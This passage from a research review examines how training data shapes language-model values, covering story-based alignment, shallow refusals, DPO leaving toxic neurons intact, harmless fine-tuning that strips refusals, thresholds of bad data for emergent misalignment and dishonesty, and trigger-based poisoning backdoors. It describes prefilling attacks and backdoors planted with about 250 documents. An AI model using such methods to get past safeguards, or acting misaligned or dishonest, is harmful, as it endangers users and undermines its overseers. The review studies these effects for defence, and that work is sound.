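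Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. Documents did influence what the model learned when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions that it had no earlier connection with. If they are right, documents can more easily add an association than remove one. That would make it harder for a developer to replace what a model has learned about AI from decades of fiction. Anthropic's stories may have avoided the problem by adding examples of good conduct, without presenting bad conduct as good.

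### Characters who aren't AI

Models also pick up behaviour from stories about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The fine-tuned model gave such advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. The original model gave harmful advice to rude users 0.3 per cent of the time.

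The assistant tends to pick up more from characters that resemble it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. When a prompt told the model to be unhelpful, it leaned towards the dismissive characters' habit instead. The assistant even picked up more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

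In these experiments the assistant wrote the stories at a user's request, which probably ties them more closely to its own character than a novel in a pretraining corpus would be tied. Even so, a story about a kind, knowledgeable person who turns vindictive could set a worse example for an assistant than one about a robot that wants to destroy the world. Tice and colleagues' blocklist would remove the story about the robot but keep the one about the person.

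## Whether a small set of good examples can override pretraining

Anthropic made its models behave better with only 14 million tokens of stories, and other researchers have changed models with far less. Whether a model behaves better on ordinary prompts is a separate question from whether the improvement survives further training and whether the old tendency is gone. Almost all the evidence that small datasets can override pretraining comes from ordinary prompts.

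### Eighty texts, then a thousand

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each of eight sensitive subjects. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted it to oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were about general topics such as housing in San Francisco, and only ten covered subjects the model had handled badly.

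They did this with models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. To check whether good prose alone would help, they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, scored how well the answer matched the intended position, and Perspective API scored its toxicity.

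The models trained on the 80 texts did better than the original models on both measures, and the control models' toxicity scores fell in between. The effect was greatest in the largest model, which had the highest toxicity score before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, and that a developer could teach a model nearly any position this way.

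However, the test questions had the same format as the training questions. In a different test, some of the smaller fine-tuned models still completed phrases such as "Muslims are" with words about terrorism. None of the tests involved jailbreaks or further training.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant.

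Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Most of these prompts tested how useful the answers were, not how the model handled harmful requests. Only 13 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. After training, the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implied. It had learned something about refusing from these examples, but not enough for a public product.

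### Choosing a voice the model already has

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. The mixture formula also suggests that a few examples could be enough. An ideal predictor needs −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits of evidence, to single out a voice that makes up 2 per cent of the corpus. For a voice that makes up only a millionth of the corpus, it needs about 20 bits, which a handful of distinctive examples could supply.

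Words such as "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to test, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a measurable quantity. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : program P, using θ, scores at least δ on T }

The program includes any prompt, training data or parameter changes it needs. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes performed well on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Reaching the best performance with a base model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude.

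These results support the hypothesis for capabilities, although critics point to tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. The experiments did not cover values. If the hypothesis also holds for values, a few kilobytes of examples could improve a model's values, but a similarly small amount of data may be enough to undo the improvement.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

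A few words of refusal can make a base model look safe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Llama-2-7B 330 harmful requests, and 68.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The model had already learned in pretraining that text opening with such an apology rarely goes on to explain how to commit a crime.

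Safety training seems to take advantage of this shortcut. The chat version of the same model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the requests. Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models' next-token probabilities along harmful answers that another model had written. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the tokens of a harmful answer h to a request x, then

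P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making the model less likely to start one, while leaving it just as likely to continue one already started. Someone who supplies the opening can then get the rest. The chat model continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 per cent of the time when given the first 40.

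Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so the grader has few harmful continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that supervised fine-tuning and DPO lead to the same concentration on early tokens.

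Better training can teach a model to refuse even after its answer has begun with harmful text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The rate of harmful continuations fell to 2.8 per cent when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 4.5 per cent when it was given 40. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

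Evidence also suggests that models can detect harm partway through an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into a partly written answer and reads the activations on those tokens. These activations distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, while the activations on the answer's own words give a much weaker signal.

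Refusals may be an unusually shallow kind of good conduct, because a model can settle whether to refuse in its first word but has to stay honest or respectful throughout an answer. Solaiman and Dennison may therefore have trained values that go deeper than refusals, but they didn't measure this.

### How DPO routes around toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the old tendency inside the network. They used GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Each of its layers contains 4,096 units called neurons, and a neuron has two vectors. The key, k, determines which activations make the neuron fire, and the value, v, is what the neuron adds to the activations when it does. For activations x, the neurons in a layer together add

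Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where σ is a function that keeps the contribution of poorly matching neurons close to zero.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the model's final activations lowered its toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

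The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors barely changed. They and every other part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so the activations matched the toxic neurons' keys less well and those neurons fired less.

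If the toxic vectors were still usable after DPO, making them fire again should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to the score before DPO. They chose the factor of ten themselves, so the close match means little, but the test does show that editing seven vectors is enough to make the model about as toxic as before.

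Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later corrected part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons, some of which pushed towards toxicity. The value vectors again hardly changed, so the tendency towards toxicity remains in the model after DPO.

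The order of the pretraining data may affect how much of the tendency remains after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model trained on a constant 40 per cent share of misaligned samples with one whose share rises from 5 to 80 per cent, for about the same total. Judged by their outputs, fine-tuning on good examples worked about equally well for both models, but it aligned the internal representations more selectively in the model with the rising share.

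### What harmless fine-tuning does

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on harmless data for their own purposes. Qi and colleagues did this with two chat models, then measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
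| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The damage depends on both the model and the data. When Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to discourage large changes to the first five tokens of an answer, Llama's rate after training on the summaries was only 3.2 per cent, and it learned to summarise almost as well. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the comparison of probabilities, because protecting the opening tokens preserved the refusals.

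A more recent test showed much greater damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on harmless instructions. They either adjusted all the parameters or used LoRA, a method that takes less computation and trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

| Harmless training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers | Qwen, MMLU |
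|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The training settings were harsh. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and few companies would use a model so badly damaged. The Qwen result after 100 examples is better evidence that training on harmless examples can selectively remove refusals, because the model lost less than five points on MMLU. The LoRA results show that lighter training can avoid most of the harm, at least with little data.

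Extra safety training beforehand offered little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on roughly 10,000 refusals until it gave no harmful answers, but then training it on 100 harmless examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 59.6 per cent. Choosing examples that conflicted least with safe behaviour helped somewhat, but the rate always stayed above 50 per cent.

The style of the data matters too. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples in a single style, such as requests for a list. Afterwards the model is most vulnerable to harmful requests in that style, even if they ask for that style in different words.

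Guo and colleagues argue that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. As evidence, they decoded the fine-tuned model's activations layer by layer. Refusal words still became more likely in the later layers, but compliance words ended up more likely than refusal words. The researchers also restored most of the model's preference for refusing by copying in the final layer's activations from the safe model. This result was almost guaranteed, since those activations determine the next word nearly directly.

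Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Just starting the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the rate in the heavily safety-trained Llama from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety training survived inside the model. But Qi and colleagues got much the same effect from base models with no safety training, so the effect may only reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

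Further training doesn't always undo good behavior this easily. Training on code and exam questions barely changed the choices of Tice and colleagues' models, and a little training on correct answers reverses most emergent misalignment. Refusals may be more fragile because harmless instruction data trains models to start every answer by complying.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation for why later training undoes good conduct. They argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because pretraining used so much more data, and they call this tendency *elasticity*.

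Their argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter file. A model has limited capacity, and if it has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one together, it saves more space overall by fitting the huge one well. Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, and a small third dataset then disturbs the model. Under the paper's assumptions, the fit to D₂ worsens faster than the fit to D₁ by a factor of roughly

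k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars denote the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

Here the dataset's size acts as the spring's stiffness, and the change in the distance between the model's distribution and the dataset's (ΔD_KL) acts as the stretch. If all of Olmo 3's post-training tokens are counted as D₂, k would be about 130.

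The derivation assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which mattered a great deal in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. The number 130 is therefore not a realistic estimate of how quickly Olmo 3 would lose its good conduct.

The experiments give some support to the general idea. Ji and colleagues tested for what they call rebound by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were safe and unsafe answers in one version, and positive and negative film reviews in the other. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and could end up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretraining behaviour.

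They repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on snapshots of TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in later snapshots. Solaiman and Dennison found that good examples worked best in the largest models. The two results may be consistent, because large models could learn more from a few examples, whether good or bad.

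The second round of training in the rebound tests used bad examples, which weakens the tests. A model that becomes unsafe after training on unsafe answers may be learning from them rather than returning to its earlier state. Training on harmless data would have been a better test.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than to move it to a later one. They saved snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on text generated by earlier ones, and vice versa. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's text gave the lower loss in every case, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on general instructions. However, the two losses were measured on different texts, and the earlier snapshot's text may just be easier to predict.

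Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same process without relying on dataset size. Their equations include a force that depends on the new training data and a rebound force that depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its distribution of answers has become. This could explain why models with more good examples fell faster, even if the volume of pretraining data played no part.

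If elasticity comes from the pretraining data, then cleaning that data should make later alignment more durable. Ji and colleagues suggest this, though they consider the cleaning expensive. They did not compare models trained on cleaned and uncleaned corpora, which would have been the most direct test of whether negative examples cause the rebound.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or DPO on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which could in principle change a model more deeply, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce, and others in which prolonged training leads to new abilities. These studies concern reasoning, and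 no one seems to have run the equivalent test on values. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models or for those aligned with reinforcement learning.

Whether a small set of good examples can override pretraining might depend on the training method, and Lee and colleagues suggest one reason why. DPO and many forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, to protect the abilities it learned in pretraining. This penalty strongly favours the smallest changes that bypass toxicity. Longer training with a weaker penalty might remove more of the toxic tendency, but it could also remove good behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

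## How much bad fine-tuning data it takes to change a model

Ji and colleagues made well-behaved models worse by fine-tuning them on as few as 100 bad examples, with no other data mixed in. A company that collects answers from contractors or customers is more likely to end up with some bad answers among many good ones. Estimates of how large the bad share can get before a model's broader behaviour changes range from 1 per cent to over 75 per cent.

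### Mixtures of good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that combined good and bad answers in different proportions. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and another mixed correct with subtly wrong health advice. On their 44 test questions, misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong. In the code series, misaligned answers did not appear until three quarters of the code was insecure, and even then the misalignment was mild.

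The model's activations changed at a much lower share of bad data. The "toxic persona" latent, which had controlled misalignment in Wang and colleagues' steering tests, became substantially more active when 5 per cent of the examples (300 out of 6,000) were bad. Models trained on these mixtures still scored zero on the misalignment test. The researchers suggest monitoring such latents as an early warning, although a developer would have to know which ones to watch. They also caution that 25 per cent is not a safe limit, because studies of deliberate data poisoning have changed models with much smaller shares of bad data.

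Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same number of examples. Each mixture covered finance, health, law or code, and 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of its answers were correct. For every subject except code, they made one series of mixtures with obviously wrong answers and another with subtly wrong ones. They trained a model three times on each of the 35 mixtures.

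No mixture of good and bad code affected the moral alignment score. In finance, health and law, the score fell noticeably only when 90 per cent of the answers were wrong; the next mixture down had 75 per cent. Competence in these three subjects followed a similar curve, rising steeply as the share of correct answers went from 10 to 25 per cent and then levelling off.

The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of bad data. Its results section calls the effect of 10 to 25 per cent wrong answers insignificant, but its conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10 per cent. The alignment curves support the results section. The confusion may come partly from the comparison model, which is marked "100 per cent correct" but is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. Its lead over the fine-tuned models therefore includes any damage from fine-tuning itself.

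### Why the thresholds differ

The two studies' results on health advice differ even though the model and the dataset size were the same, and a likely reason is the scoring. Wang and colleagues sampled answers and counted how many crossed a threshold. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. If a model would give a harmful answer one time in ten, a test at temperature 0 could miss it completely.

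Both studies found that code had less effect than advice. Li and colleagues, who dispute the persona account of emergent misalignment, have evidence that format is part of the reason. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as chatty programming advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble advice data more than code. Wang and colleagues add that models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. The threshold for code is therefore high partly because this test detects little misalignment even when all the code is insecure.

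A test of honesty gave a much lower threshold. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into a general instruction dataset. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, for example when it has to sell a product with a harmful ingredient. With 1 per cent bad data, honesty scores were 25 per cent lower than before fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8 per cent lower for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

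Their second benchmark, which measures how often a model's answers contradict its own reasoning, gave erratic results. Llama's deception rate was 25.7 per cent with no bad data, 21.1 per cent with 5 per cent bad data, 30.6 per cent with 30 per cent, and 26.7 per cent with 50 per cent. Some categories have so few questions that one answer moves the rate by about six points. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from 1 to 5 per cent bad data, with milder effects at lower shares. But this evidence isn't fully independent, because Hu also worked on an earlier edition of that report.

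The threshold also depends on the kind of good data in the mixture. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat instead of secure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time in every mixture, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. It still misbehaved when prompts resembled the code data. On the standard questions, making 10 per cent of the data ordinary chat apparently prevented misaligned answers more effectively than making 25 per cent secure code did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Chat examples probably work better because they show the model how to answer the kind of question used in the test.

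| Study | Bad data | Good data | Sign of change | Bad share at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Misaligned answers | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misaligned answers | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Either of these | Same subject | More active "toxic persona" latent | 5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health or legal advice | Same subject | Lower moral alignment | Above 75% |
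| Ouyang and colleagues | Bad code | Correct code | Lower moral alignment | Not at any share tested |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary chat | Misaligned answers | Below 0.4% of answers even at 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | General instructions | Lower honesty | 1% |

These shares of bad data don't account for model size or training length. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code alone, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run. Bad advice seems to misalign smaller models too. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that it misaligned every model they tried, including one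 with a billion parameters.

In the runs that did produce misalignment, the models learned the narrow task first. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of about 40 training steps, or roughly 1,000 of the 5,400 examples, but did not yet show significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3 per cent of the usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment while keeping nearly all the task performance. A dataset that misaligns a model under some training settings can therefore be much less harmful under others.

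### Good examples during and after bad training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for the most useful good examples to add to a bad dataset. They were thinking of companies that let customers fine-tune a model and can't check every dataset by hand. They scored each candidate answer by comparing its loss under deliberately misaligned models with its loss under the original one:

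s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the average loss per token, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. An answer scores high when the original model assigns it a high probability and the misaligned models assign it a low one. The misaligned models were trained on subjects other than the one being tested, so the method didn't require knowing in advance what the customer would upload.

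Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the models answer ordinary questions incoherently, so the researchers removed the refusals. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the bad examples plus either selected or random good ones, equal to 5 per cent of the bad examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, then the share of bad answers to questions on the subject of the training data.

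| Bad data | General: nothing added | General: 5% random | General: 5% selected | Same subject: nothing added | Same subject: 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

The selected examples cut general misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the random ones by 87 per cent, though each figure comes from a single training run. Most of the benefit therefore came from including any general good examples. Neither kind stopped the models from learning the specific bad behaviour in their training data. For example, the model trained on bad medical advice still gave bad medical advice.

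*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also finds that the type of good example matters. It studies GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, another dataset that causes emergent misalignment. Adding examples in which a model reports on itself worked better than adding ordinary instruction data.

Good examples can also repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain a GPT-4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper reports 120), only 0.1 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

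The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Like the examples Kaczér and colleagues added, the health advice mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading and did less to reduce the insecure coding itself. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

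Good examples are not necessarily about forty times as powerful as bad ones, even though 140 of them undid the effect of 6,000. Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of bad examples that would misalign the model, and fewer might have been enough. Paulo and colleagues found that about 300 examples of bad career advice, or 5 per cent of their dataset, misaligned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as much as the full set did. GPT-4o had also been trained extensively to behave well before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, so the secure examples only had to restore behaviour it had already learned.

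### When the number of examples matters more than their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case where a fixed number of bad documents didn't become less dangerous as the training set grew, so the share of bad documents wasn't what mattered in that case. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 bad documents to the training data, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

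A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The result also held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. In a fine-tuning experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

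The share of bad documents in the whole corpus is the wrong measure here because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Practically all documents that contain the trigger are bad, however much other text the corpus has. Clean documents contain almost no examples of anything else following the trigger, so adding more of them does not weaken what the model learns from the bad ones.

A value such as honesty is different, because it shows in ordinary situations that appear millions of times in a corpus. To make a model generally dishonest, bad documents would have to outweigh good ones in those situations, so their share should matter more. The models in these experiments behaved normally without the trigger. Llama still refused harmful requests that lacked it, which suggests that the planted examples added an exception without changing its general behaviour. Gibberish is also very simple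 behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They did not test whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training. In the German version, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

Clean data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the archaic bird names that make some models answer as if it were the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird name, each starting with the name Michael and answered with an obsolete bird name. Only 8.1 per cent of the model's answers to general questions from "Michael" then sounded like the nineteenth century. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent for "Michael" but stayed low for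 other users.

Their explanation is that the first dataset doesn't show which feature of the prompt the odd answers depend on. Every example contains both a question about birds and the name Michael, and the model tends to associate the old-fashioned style with the question about birds. The added examples show that such questions usually get modern answers, so the name becomes the better predictor of the old-fashioned style. The same contrast may have helped in pretraining, where ordinary documents show that text without the trigger doesn't turn into gibberish.

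This effect required both a minimum number of bad examples and enough similar clean ones to contrast with them, so neither the share nor the number of bad examples is enough to predict it. With 5,000 examples in total, the old-fashioned style was most common at intermediate shares of archaic names and rare when nearly all or nearly none of the names were archaic. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate fell from 77.3 to 7.7 per cent when the researchers kept the larger total but cut the number of archaic examples from 600 to 100.

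### Which bad examples matter most

Counting examples treats them all as equally harmful. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each one contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but with thousands of examples this takes far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

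dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ)

Here φ measures the behaviour of interest, such as how readily the model gives harmful answers. The example is zₘ, its weight in training is wₘ, the loss on it is ℓ, and the trained parameters are θ*. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes, and the Hessian H describes how the total training loss curves around θ*. Multiplying ∇ℓ by −H⁻¹ gives the change in the parameters if the example had slightly more weight. Parameters that strongly affect the loss on the rest of the data move less. Multiplying by ∇φ converts this into a change in behaviour.

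Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient of the example's loss is −0.4, the curvature is 2 and the gradient of the behaviour is 0.5. The influence is then −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1. The positive sign means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

The full Hessian is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it or compare the directions of the two gradients instead. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't capture how examples affect each other. The best check is therefore to remove the examples with the highest or lowest estimates and retrain.

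Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times on each version of the dataset. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. The results were almost the same when they repeated the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant.

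Some of the examples help explain the rise to 55 per cent. One of the least influential answers recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. This is poor advice, but a normal assistant might say something similar, so it could have diluted the effect of the worse examples. One of the most influential tells a landscaper to prepare for a career in interior design by watching only home renovation shows. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. Wang and colleagues had found subtly wrong advice slightly more harmful than obviously wrong advice, but their grader excluded absurd answers, while Paulo and colleagues appear to have scored only alignment.

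Models trained on only the 5 per cent of examples ranked least influential still gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while other selections of the same size produced up to 60 per cent. A good harm classifier isn't necessarily the best guide to which examples to remove. In a dataset that was half good and half bad advice, a classifier called WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and more accurately than influence estimates did. Yet removing the fifth of the data with the highest estimated influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful.

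Influence estimates carry over only partly from one model to another. Paulo and colleagues computed them for ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. Two training runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering one model's training data with another model's estimates usually worked, but less well than using the model's own. Using estimates from a model in the same family didn't reliably help. For example, filtering data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with the 14-billion-parameter version's estimates had only half as much effect as using the smaller model's own. A developer who computes influence on a small model to save money could therefore miss many of the examples that most influence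 a large one.

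## When good examples hide the bad ones instead of cancelling them

Estimates of how much bad data a model can tolerate mostly come from ordinary test questions. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions in a form that resembled the bad training examples, models that had previously answered well gave bad answers. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. Good examples can therefore confine bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it.

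### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, then asked them the eight standard questions in two ways. They either gave the model only the question or also used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) to instruct it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. When 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the plain questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3 per cent of answers in the Python format. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in that format.

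When questions were in the Python format, a dataset with 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent good chat was hardly safer than one with 90 per cent insecure code, where the misalignment rate was 25.0 per cent. The format also brings out the full range of emergent misalignment, not just bad code.

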